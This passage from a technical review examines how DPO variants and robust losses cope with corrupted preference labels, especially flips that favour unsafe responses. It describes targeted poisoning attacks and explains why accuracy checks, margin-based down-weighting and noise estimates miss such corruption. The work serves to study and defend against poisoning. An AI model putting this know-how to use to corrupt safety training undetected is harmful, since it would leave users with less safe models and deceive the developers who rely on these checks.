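Afzali and colleagues report the most relevant results on how cDPO and rDPO handle flips that favour harmful responses. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH data with such flips at rates of 5%, 10% or 15%. They then used a reward model trained on clean data to score the harmfulness of Llama's answers to 250 prompts, with higher scores meaning more harm.

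| Loss | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| cDPO | 3.76 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| rDPO | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |

At 15% the order matches the worked example, with rDPO the most harmful and cDPO the least. At 5% the order is reversed. rDPO gets worse as the share of flips grows, which fits the derivation, but the differences are small and there is no series with random flips or clean labels for comparison. Neither correction protected reliably, and the results don't show which is worse.

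In a further experiment, Afzali and colleagues combined clean helpfulness data with harmlessness pairs whose labels were all reversed, plus some pairs biased towards length. Almost every label about harmlessness was wrong, although there were only a tenth as many reversed pairs as helpfulness pairs. The harmfulness scores were 2.60 for DPO, 2.62 for cDPO and 2.49 for rDPO, so the two corrections made almost no difference, as one would expect when most labels on a topic are wrong.

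The paper's method, CNRPO, did better in both experiments, with scores between 2.54 and 2.94 in the first and 2.21 in the second. But CNRPO needs an extra dataset with examples of each bias, so the developer has to know which biases to look for.

### Why average accuracy is a poor alarm

Developers commonly check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that this accuracy can stay almost unchanged while the reward signal weakens considerably.

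Wu began with choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Fifty online annotators compared pairs of AI responses. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. The annotators caught only 18 of the 200 swaps. When an experimenter urged language-model judges to switch to the other response, they usually did, at a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models. If everyone who applied such pressure wanted the same kind of answer, the resulting errors would all favour that kind of answer.

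Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, but stayed above 61%. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's average margin had already halved at 16.3% swaps, while Gemma's halved at 32.6%.

The formulas for random flips explain the gap. If honest annotators agree 90% of the time, the fitted margin halves when about 19% of labels flip, but the better response still scores higher until 50% flip. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect the shrinking margin. Wu's models still lost some accuracy, probably because finite data make small margins unreliable.

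A weaker signal matters when a developer uses the reward model to choose between responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each corrupted reward model scored highest, and rescored the selections with the model trained on unswapped labels. Selecting from many responses raised that second score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on unswapped labels, and by almost nothing when 50% of the labels were swapped. But every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen steady improvement.

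Random swaps made the reward model less certain but did not increase its confident errors. The share of test pairs it ranked correctly with confidence fell from 39% to almost none at 50% swaps. Directional corruption above the reversal threshold should produce confident errors on the kind of pair it affects.

Wu also tested whether the clarity of the corrupted pairs matters, by swapping the labels on 30% of pairs, either those with the largest margins (easy pairs) or those with the smallest (hard pairs). The table shows how often each resulting DeBERTa model disagreed with the one trained on unswapped labels.

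| Swapped labels | Disagreement with the unswapped model |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30%, easy pairs | 23% |
| 30%, hard pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

In Wu's experiments, corrupting the hard pairs was nearly as destructive as removing all information from the labels, while corrupting the easy pairs did little more harm than random swaps. So structured errors are not always much worse than random ones at the same rate. Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from hard pairs. This is surprising given the linear analysis, where a flip shifts the gradient in proportion to the difference between the two responses, because one would expect that difference to be larger on easy pairs. The result held for both of Wu's models but needs repeating on other data. It also does not show the effect of direction, since a hard pair can favour either kind of response.

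Average accuracy also has a weakness specific to directional corruption, which is that it can barely change when a model gets a small topic wrong. In the worked example with 10,000 pairs, a model that ranks both groups correctly agrees with 90% of honest test labels. If it reverses its preference on the 1,000 safety pairs, agreement falls to 82%, which a careful developer would probably notice. If it reverses only on the 100 pairs about medicine doses, agreement falls to 89.2%. This 0.8-point drop is slightly smaller than the one Wu measured for 10% random swaps, although the model now gives the wrong answer on a whole topic.

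The problem is worse when the test labels come from the same corrupted source. If the test set contains the same share of directional flips as the training set, 80% of its safety labels favour the riskier response. A model that has learned the corrupted preference then agrees with 89% of the test labels, while a model that still prefers safe responses agrees with only 83%. A test set with random flips can still be used to compare models, as noted earlier, but a developer who used this one to choose a model or tune $\varepsilon$ could select the less safe model.

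Better statistical tests only partly solve the problem. Wu could detect even 10% random swaps by comparing several models trained on swapped labels with models trained on clean ones, but a developer whose only dataset may be corrupted has no clean model to compare against.

### Safety scores that survived heavy noise

The ordinal-feedback experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences* seem to suggest that safety training is hard to damage. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings, either by moving each one by one level (*systematic shift*) or by replacing it with a random level (*random noise*).

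| Corruption | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.897 |
| Shift, 50% | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| Shift, 100% | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Random, 50% | 0.757 | 0.878 |
| Random, 75% | 0.722 | 0.743 |
| Random, 100% | 0.532 | 0.480 |

Shifting every rating left the RewardBench average unchanged and lowered the average on a second test, RM-Bench, from 0.654 to 0.647. Safety also held up well under random noise. With half the ratings replaced, the RewardBench safety score fell by only two points, while the average fell by nearly nine.

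Despite its name, the systematic shift has no consistent direction. Each affected rating is equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancel. A one-level shift also never reverses a preference, since a rating of +1 can become 0 or +2, but not −1. The researchers say the model's learned thresholds, the cut-off points between rating levels, absorb systematic bias, but these shifts contain hardly any net bias to absorb.

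An annotator who favours unsafe responses would shift ratings on safety pairs only towards the riskier response. If the shift were two levels, a slight preference for the safer response would become a slight preference for the riskier one, a moderate preference would become a tie, and only the strongest preferences would still favour the safer response, though less strongly. The thresholds could not correct this, because the model uses the same set for all pairs and the shift would affect only the safety pairs.

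The random noise also reverses fewer preferences than the percentage of ratings replaced. A replacement rating has a three in seven chance of landing on the wrong side of the scale, so replacing 50% of ratings reverses only about 21% of preferences. Replacing 75% reverses about 32%, turns another 11% into ties, and leaves about 57% favouring the better response. Correct preferences therefore still outnumber reversed ones, as they do under random flips, and the high safety scores are evidence only about scattered errors.

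The individual scores also vary considerably from run to run. The reasoning score, for example, was 0.804 without noise, 0.726 with 75% of ratings shifted and 0.881 with all of them shifted. The additional errors probably did not improve the model's reasoning, so a change of a few points in any one category is weak evidence.

### The comparison that is missing

*CompassDPO* (2026) covers the random half of the ideal experiment, reporting results on clean test data for up to 30% random flips in a subset of PKU-SafeRLHF. cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly than plain DPO but still got noticeably worse at the higher flip rates. Dr. DPO did better than either, and the paper's own method did best. Uniform corrections can therefore help on safety data when the flips are random, though less than the theory predicts for unlimited data.

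Yang and colleagues tested random and targeted flips on a noise-robust version of DPO that relies on the same kind of cancellation as rDPO. It performed strongly under random flips but not under the targeted attack. They attribute the failure to the loss's assumption that flips are independent and random, whereas the attacker chose a fixed set of pairs. Two other variants, designed for shifts in the data distribution, were relatively stable under the attack, but even without an attack they departed from the policy that clean DPO would learn. The study is probably the best direct evidence that robustness to random flips doesn't carry over to targeted ones. However, targeted flips don't necessarily favour unsafe responses.

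*PoisonBench*, described earlier, did test rDPO against triggered flips that lowered harmlessness and found little protection, but without random flips at the same rate.

No published study appears to compare how cDPO or rDPO performs under random flips and under an equal rate of flips that favour unsafe responses. The results of Afzali and colleagues are not directly comparable with those of *CompassDPO*, because the two studies use different data and measure harm differently. The claim that these losses fail under directional corruption therefore rests on the derivation and on related experiments.

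Most of those experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how the results would change with size. Wu's larger model needed about twice as many random swaps before its margin halved. But if larger models are better at telling topics apart, as suggested earlier, clean labels on other topics would protect a corrupted topic less.

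## Methods that limit the influence of suspect pairs

cDPO and rDPO apply one correction to every pair. Other methods give some pairs less weight than others, without deciding what the label on those pairs should have been. Most of them judge a pair by the model's own margin. A label that contradicts what the model has learned from the other pairs has a negative margin and a high loss, so these methods reduce its effect.

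This works under random flips, because correct labels outnumber flipped ones and the flipped ones stand out. But in the earlier worked example, directional flips left the safety group with 800 labels for the riskier response and 200 for the safer one. A model trained on those labels gives negative margins to the 200 labels for the safer response, all of which are correct.

### Dr. DPO: less weight for labels the model fits badly

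Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, replaces the average of the pair losses $\ell_i$ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

where $\beta'$ is a new setting, separate from the $\beta$ of DPO. Each pair then has a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, which is small when the loss is high. Yang and colleagues point out that a high loss can also come from a correct label on a difficult comparison.

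The formula simplifies at $\beta' = 1$, the value that both Yang and colleagues and *CompassDPO* used. Since $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$, the term $e^{-\ell}$ is just $\sigma(m)$, and minimising the loss means maximising the average of $\sigma(m)$. The symmetric sigmoid loss described earlier has the same minimum. Dr. DPO at this setting therefore tolerates random flips without knowing their rate, but it also drives the safety margin towards minus infinity when most safety labels are wrong. (Training on small batches only approximates this.) For $\beta'$ above 1, a group's margin settles at

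$$m = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $\beta' = 2$ every margin is twice that of plain DPO, so the corrupted safety group goes from −1.39 to −2.77.

These larger margins may explain part of Dr. DPO's success on safety tests. *CompassDPO* compares the methods on Llama-3.2-3B with no added flips. A safety classifier marked 25.4% of answers as unsafe after cDPO, 11.3% after DPO, 4.1% after rDPO and 2.4% after Dr. DPO. The margins implied by the methods' formulas increase in the same order, and the unsafe rates also fell in this order on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, Dr. DPO ended very close to plain DPO in Yang and colleagues' run without an attack, which doesn't fit the pattern.

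### R3M: a cap on each label's pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds an adjustable number $\delta_i$ to the margin of each pair and fits it together with the reward. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

A positive $\delta_i$ accounts for an unexpected label as an annotator's mistake, so the rewards don't have to change as much to fit it. The penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$, known as an $\ell_1$ penalty, keeps $\delta_i$ at exactly zero unless the label fits badly enough. For a given reward model the best value is

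$$\delta_i = \max\Big(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m_i,\; 0\Big),$$

so the extra step costs almost nothing to compute.

With this value substituted back, R3M gives each label a training weight of $\sigma(-m)$, as in DPO, but capped at $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a label with margin −3 has weight 0.5 instead of 0.95. The cap weakens flipped labels when most labels are correct. In the corrupted safety group most labels are flipped, so the cap weakens the 200 correct ones. The margin settles at −1.95 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and −3.66 for $\lambda = 0.1$, both worse than with DPO. R3M would also report exactly those 200 pairs as outliers, because they are the ones with a nonzero $\delta_i$.

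Bukharin and colleagues are among the few who tested such a method, R3M, on errors that were not random. They trained simulated robots to run and hop, using labels from three kinds of faulty annotator. One made more mistakes on close calls, and another was called "irrational". The third, called "myopic", judged a clip of movement mostly by how it ended, so its errors favoured clips that ended well. R3M did better than standard RLHF on every task with all three annotators. The myopic case resembles directional corruption most closely, but a clip that ends well is often the better clip overall, so wrong labels need not have been in the majority for any recognisable kind of clip. R3M also improved on DPO in their language experiments, which used Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summarisation, but the label flips added there were random.

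### GAPO: sensitivity to a small change in the model

GAPO applies the same small change to the model for all pairs and gives less weight to those whose margin drops sharply as a result. The idea is that a preference the model has learned well should survive the change.

In a linear model, a small change $d$ to the parameters changes a pair's margin in proportion to $v \cdot d$, where $v$ is the feature difference between its two responses, and reversing the label reverses the sign of that change. Safety pairs with the same features would therefore receive only two weights, one for the 800 labels that favour the riskier response and one for the 200 that favour the safer one. To restore the right order, each of the 200 would need more than four times the weight of each of the 800, but sensitivity to $d$ doesn't indicate which labels are correct. This fits the earlier experiment with length-based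 flips, where GAPO lost its advantage over plain DPO at the highest flip rate.

### CompassDPO: a budget for mixing and a cap on high losses

CompassDPO changes the loss in two steps within each batch. First, it mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label, using a weight $w_i$ for each pair:

$$(1-w_i)\,\ell(m_i) + w_i\,\ell(-m_i).$$

This is the cDPO formula with a separate $w_i$ for each pair instead of one $\varepsilon$. It subtracts $w_i$ from the label's pull on the margin, so a weight of 0.95 cancels that pull when the margin is −3. The method ranks pairs by how much the loss would fall if the label were reversed, which equals $-m_i$. Only pairs with the most negative margins get a nonzero weight, and the average weight in a batch cannot exceed a budget, normally 0.3. Mixing starts after the first 30% of training because early margins are unreliable. Without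 this delay, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO.

The second step takes the 30% of pairs in the batch with the highest losses and lowers those losses part of the way to the threshold, most strongly for the most extreme ones. This weakens the pairs' gradients without removing them. In tests of each step alone, capping helped more than mixing. Removing all of the loss above the threshold made models slightly safer but less capable and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

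Both steps depend on what the model learned during the first 30% of training. In the worked example, the model has learned to prefer the riskier response in the safety group. The 200 correct labels therefore have negative margins, and at 2% of the dataset they fit easily within the budget. On those pairs, CompassDPO would push the model towards the riskier response and cap the loss. With only 300 directional flips, 60% of the group's labels would still favour the safer response, and the same steps would mainly counteract labels favouring the riskier one.

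The table gives the percentage of Pythia-2.8B's answers that MD-Judge, an automated safety classifier, marked as unsafe in the random-flip tests on PKU-SafeRLHF mentioned earlier. Before preference training, MD-Judge marked 73.3% as unsafe.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
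| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO had the lowest unsafe rate at every noise level, but most of its lead over DPO was already present with no flipped labels. As flips increased from 0 to 30%, the unsafe rate rose by 9 points for CompassDPO, 12 for DPO, 15 for Dr. DPO and 8 for rDPO. The results are therefore stronger evidence that CompassDPO produces safer models than that it resists noise. A second classifier gave lower rates overall, with CompassDPO rising only from 3.0% to 4.1%.

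These flips in the safety data were random and did not favour unsafe answers, so the model's margins could still help identify which labels were wrong.

### Hölder-DPO: extreme outliers lose their effect

In classical robust statistics, an estimator meets a strict standard for outliers if it is *redescending*, meaning that a data point's influence rises at first as the point moves away from the rest, then falls back to zero. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) apply this standard to DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, asking how much a flipped label changes the fitted model as the label's margin goes to minus infinity. For DPO, cDPO and rDPO, the influence doesn't fall to zero, because the weight on the label's gradient approaches a nonzero constant.

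They say the same of Dr. DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, because the weight Dr. DPO gives a label is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-m)$, which goes to zero. The disagreement may come from whether the weights are scaled over the whole dataset or only over the flipped pairs.

Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, is

$$\ell_{\text{H}}(m) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma},$$

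where a larger $\gamma$ discounts badly fitting labels more strongly. The pull of a label is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\sigma(-m)^2$, which vanishes for extreme margins in either direction. Fujisawa and colleagues normally set $\gamma = 2$. At that value, $\ell_{\text{H}}(m) + \ell_{\text{H}}(-m) = -1$ for every margin, so the loss is symmetric in the sense defined earlier. It tolerates random flips for the same reason as the sigmoid loss, and it fails in the same way when most labels in a group are wrong.

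| Loss | Pull at $m = 0$ | Pull at $m = -3$ | Fitted safety margin at $q = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.95 | −1.39 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.95 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 0.35 | 0.21 | −2.77 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.05 | no lower limit |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.38 | 0.01 | no lower limit |

The table omits the rescaling that Dr. DPO applies equally to all pairs. The losses that down-weight badly fitting labels most strongly also perform worst on the corrupted group, because the badly fitting labels in that group are the correct ones.

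The proof that Hölder-DPO can find wrong labels assumes that the true model would give flipped labels a negligible probability. The worked example roughly satisfies this, since a flipped safety label has probability 0.1 under the clean margin of 2.20, and the loss squares that to 0.01. But a model only has that margin once it has learned the correct preference, and DPO margins start at zero however safe the reference policy was. At zero, every label has the same influence on the update, so the 800 flipped labels outweigh the correct ones.

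A higher $\gamma$ would help if the model already preferred the safer response when training began. When the model scores that response ahead by $m$, the gradient from an honest label is $e^{(\gamma-2)m}$ times as large as the gradient from a flipped one. With $\gamma = 4$ and a starting margin above 0.69, the 200 honest labels would outweigh the 800 flipped ones, and the model would keep the right preference. A developer could create that margin by training first on a small set of trusted labels, but this brings in outside information.

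Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO with random flips. With 40% of labels flipped in a dataset of conversations in 35 languages, GPT-4 judged Ministral-8B's answers better than the dataset's preferred responses 63.1% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, compared with 60.6% after Dr. DPO, 58.0% after DPO and 57.4% after rDPO. The four methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model.

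### Estimating the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's data

Hölder-DPO also produces an estimate of how many labels are wrong. After training, it rescales the label probabilities $\sigma(m_i)$ to weights $u_i$ that sum to one, and calculates

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i u_i^{1+\gamma}}.$$

If the model fits a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels equally well and gives the rest zero probability, this formula returns $\varepsilon$. The method then flags that share of the pairs, choosing those with the least probable labels.

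On Anthropic's HH data, with the small model Phi-2, the estimate was about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues supported this figure by noting that it agreed with earlier reports of inconsistent labels. They also read some of the flagged pairs and found many in which the prompt should have been refused but both responses gave the information. Finally, removing the flagged pairs before training raised the win rate of every method they tried, and DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

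None of this compares the estimate with true labels. If both responses to a harmful request are unsafe, the pair may be nearly tied and neither label would be wrong, so some of the 25% are probably not flips. Removing such pairs could still improve training. The estimate also depends on $\gamma$. In a test on film reviews with 40% random flips, it was 24% at $\gamma = 2$, 31% at $\gamma = 4$ and 44% at $\gamma = 8$. An estimate of about 25% at $\gamma = 2$ could therefore come from a higher true rate. But on a manually improved version of the HH data with added random flips, the estimates were nearly exact with the same Phi-2 model.

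Directional corruption would distort the estimate without making it look unusual. In the worked example, a model that fits every majority label would give low probability to 1,100 labels: 900 honest minority labels on helpfulness pairs and the 200 honest labels on safety pairs. The estimated share of wrong labels would be 11%, compared with 10% before the attack. None of the 700 flipped labels would be flagged, and removing the flagged pairs would delete every label that favours the safer response.

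### Trim-K: removing the pairs that could do most harm

Trim-K Robust-DPO, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, chooses pairs using the constant gradient shift derived earlier rather than the labels or the margin. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label moves the gradient by $\beta v$ regardless of what the model has learned.

1. For each pair, compute the feature difference $v_i$ between the two responses and the score $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$. Swapping the responses changes the sign of $v_i$ but not its length, so a flipped pair has the same score as before.
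2. Choose a number $K$ that is at least as large as the number of flips an attacker could have made.
3. Sort the pairs by score, delete the $K$ highest and train ordinary DPO on the other $N-K$.

A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps the top $K$ pairs but gives them less weight, with the highest-scoring pair reduced most.

Write $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the sorted scores. For every possible set of at most $K$ flips, the gradient in training differs from the gradient of DPO on the full clean data by at most

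$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

The clean bias is the error that deleting pairs introduces even if no label is wrong. The surviving attack is the effect that flipped labels among the remaining pairs can still have, and it depends only on the highest score left after trimming. If training stays in a limited region around the reference policy, the gradient bound also limits how far the final policy can move.

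The guarantee covers unforeseen attacks, but it doesn't show that trimming helps. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$. The clean-bias term already contains that sum, so the bound for Trim-K is never tighter than the corresponding bound for plain DPO. With the worked example's equal scores and $K = 700$, the bound is $0.215\beta$ for Trim-K and $0.07\beta$ without a defence. Yang and colleagues also give a sharper bound that uses the actual clean bias, which can be much smaller, but calculating it requires the clean labels. They state that the theory doesn't rank methods.

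A score that ignores labels is unaffected by a wrong local majority, but it also can't distinguish honest pairs from flipped ones. If the safety pairs have the highest scores and Trim-K deletes 700 of them regardless of label, the remaining 300 still favour the riskier response by about four to one. If the 700 flipped pairs have the highest scores, deleting them leaves 200 labels for the safer response and 100 for the riskier one, a safety margin of 0.69. Trim-K's success therefore depends on whether the attacker chose the pairs with the largest feature differences.

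In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear policy on fixed text features, using 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data. They flipped 30% of the labels, either at random, on the pairs with the highest scores (top-impact), or on pairs chosen to steer training towards a target policy. The target was the mirror image of the clean policy across the reference policy. The table gives the KL divergence between each final policy and the one that DPO learns from clean labels (lower is better). "Anchored" methods add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

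| Method | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Anchored DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Anchored Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well against the top-impact attack, where it deleted every flipped pair. It barely improved on DPO against random flips, where rDPO did much better. Trim-K did worse than no defence against the targeted attack, because it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. The anchored version did well against this attack, but anchoring without trimming achieved most of the gain. WDPO, which guards against shifts in the data distribution, had the lowest distance under the targeted attack.

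Under the targeted attack, rDPO ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO, even though it was given the true flip rate. Dr. DPO did about as badly. These results match the derivation, since both methods amplify the preference in the labels. However, the distances don't measure safety.

A second set of tests used 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. When the targeted attack flipped 5% of labels, every anchored method was further from the clean policy than plain DPO. Anchoring helped when the attack flipped 20% or 30%. On HH-RLHF at 30%, anchored Trim-K scored 0.071 and anchored DPO 0.072, so trimming added almost nothing.

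A developer also has to guess $K$. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, Trim-K discards good data. With clean labels and $K$ set to 30% of the dataset, Trim-K ended 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. In another test, where a targeted attack had flipped 20% of the HH-RLHF labels, Trim-K's distance from the clean policy rose from 0.082 to 0.110 as $K$ increased from 0 to 32% of the data, while the anchored version stayed near 0.063. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing $K$ by closeness to the clean policy on held-out pairs. Only 15 of 36 choices were at or above the true 20%, and a real defender would have no clean policy to compare against.

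### Error that more data does not remove

With random flips at a known rate, a larger dataset eventually makes up for the noise. The theory of chosen flips gives no such assurance. Bukharin and colleagues bound the average squared error in the fitted margins by a constant times

$$\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels among $n$ pairs, $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of prompts times the number of possible responses, and $C$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first depends on the corrupted share, so it shrinks only if wrong labels grow more slowly than the dataset. The Trim-K bound behaves the same way, because doubling both $K$ and $N$ leaves it unchanged if the distribution of scores stays the same.

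As stated, the theorem isn't specific to R3M, because it sets the penalty so high that every $\delta_i$ is zero, which reduces R3M to the ordinary fit. The bound is also an average over all pairs, so it can be small even when the learned preference is reversed on a narrow topic. If directional flips move the margin on 100 medicine-dose pairs from 2.20 to −1.39, each of those pairs has a squared error of 12.8, but together they add only 0.13 to the average over 10,000 pairs.

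The worked example shows that the error can persist as the dataset grows, which an upper bound alone cannot prove. With ten times as many pairs and the same corrupted share, the safety group has 2,000 labels for the safer response and 8,000 for the riskier one. DPO still fits a margin of −1.39, with less sampling error.

More data would help against an attacker who flips 700 labels and then stops. If honest labels later bring the safety group to 10,000 pairs, 83% of the pairs favour the safer response, and every margin-based method in this section would then give less weight to the flipped labels. But annotators who share a bias add errors in proportion to the labels they produce, so collecting more of their labels leaves the wrong majority in place.

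## Methods that infer and correct wrong labels from the data alone

Ignoring a wrong label prevents it from harming training, and reversing it also recovers the correct preference. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of other pairs and scores the warning about bleach and ammonia above the response that recommends mixing them. If the label marks the second response as preferred, a method could flag the label as wrong and train on its opposite.

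The method relies on the order in which networks learn. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a network first learns patterns shared by many examples and only later memorises individual wrong labels. Partway through training, a mismatch between the network's prediction and a label is therefore some evidence that the label is wrong.

Reversing labels is riskier than dropping them, because it helps only if more than half of the reversed labels were wrong. If a method flags 100 labels and 40 of them are wrong, reversing all 100 increases the number of wrong labels from 40 to 60.

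An early method of this kind, PerpCorrect, measured disagreement by perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat a label as suspect when the preferred response has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one. This works only if the model already tends to assign lower perplexity to better responses, so they first train a surrogate model on a small set of clean labels. They then train it further on the pairs it classifies most confidently, after reversing the labels that look clearly wrong, and use it to correct the whole dataset. Three later methods, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and FA-DPO, are designed to work without trusted labels.

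### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO uses the DPO margin $m$, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. For each batch of pairs it takes these steps:

1. Standardise the margin. PLC-DPO keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of recent margins and computes $z = (m-\mu)/s$.
2. Turn $z$ into three weights that sum to one, for the label being clean, flipped or tied. The weights are proportional to

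$$c_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_d}, \qquad c_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_d}, \qquad c_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_t}.$$

3. Mix three losses in those proportions. The clean loss is the ordinary $-\log\sigma(m)$, the flip loss is $-\log\sigma(-m)$, and the tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, pulls the margin towards zero.
4. Blend the mixture with the plain DPO loss. The mixture counts for more when one of the three weights clearly dominates, up to a maximum of 85% by default.

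The constants $c$ set the weights at $z=0$, and the default temperatures are $\tau_d = 0.55$ and $\tau_t = 1.15$. If the three constants are equal, a label with $z=-1.5$ gets a flip weight of 0.98. After the blending step, 81% of the loss on that pair uses the reversed label and 18% uses the original one, so the update moves the model against the original label.

Margins are not very informative early in training, so the method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of the run. It also treats the weights as fixed within each update, so the model can't lower its loss by changing its estimate of whether a label is correct. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO. This fell to 51.6% without the flip loss and to 48.9% without the delay and the blending.

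Step 1 subtracts the mean, so a label with a positive margin below the mean gets a negative $z$. PLC-DPO can then treat a correct label on a difficult topic as a probable flip, even though the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

### RW-DPO: a price for distrusting a label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Their model of the observed label is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, $1-w_i$, for every pair:

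$$P(\text{label } i) = w_i\,\sigma(m_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the label irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses it.

If the weight for each pair were unconstrained, the model could fit any set of labels by lowering the weights of those that disagree with its predictions. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that is zero at $w_i = 1$ and rises as the weight falls. The penalty levels off at low weights, so it remains finite even when a label is fully reversed. Training alternates between updating the weights with the policy fixed and updating the policy with the weights fixed.

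The weight update first divides each margin by a robust measure of spread, without subtracting the mean. A label keeps its full weight unless its scaled margin is below a set threshold, which was −0.85 in the language-model experiments. Below this threshold, the weight falls as the margin becomes more negative, showing stronger disagreement with the label.

At the settings Luo and colleagues used for the language model, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label there. It did nearly eliminate the pull of the most suspicious labels. At a margin of −1, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.54 reduces a label's pull from 0.73 to 0.03.

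The penalty also determines which labels the method treats as wrong when those in a group conflict. Reversing every label and changing each weight from $w_i$ to $1-w_i$ leaves the likelihood the same. Luo and colleagues point out that only the penalty distinguishes a model fitted to the labels from one fitted to their opposites, and that starting from a DPO fit leads RW-DPO to the first. If 800 labels in a group conflict with 200, treating the 200 as wrong incurs a smaller penalty than treating the 800 as wrong.

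### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per pair. Suppose someone tells us the true margin $d$ of a pair, and a flip is as likely as not beforehand. Even the best possible test for a flip is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

At the clean margin of 2.20 in the worked example, this is 10%, because honest annotators choose the worse response 10% of the time and a single label doesn't show whether it is one of those choices or a flip.

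Recovering every flip among $n$ pairs requires margins that grow roughly like $\log n$. For 10,000 pairs that means a margin of about 9.2, at which honest annotators choose the worse response about once in 10,000 comparisons. Real preferences are rarely that clear, so perfect repair from single labels isn't achievable. It may still be possible to find many of the flips, since Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with enough data, RW-DPO finds almost all the clear ones, even if the share of flips stays constant.

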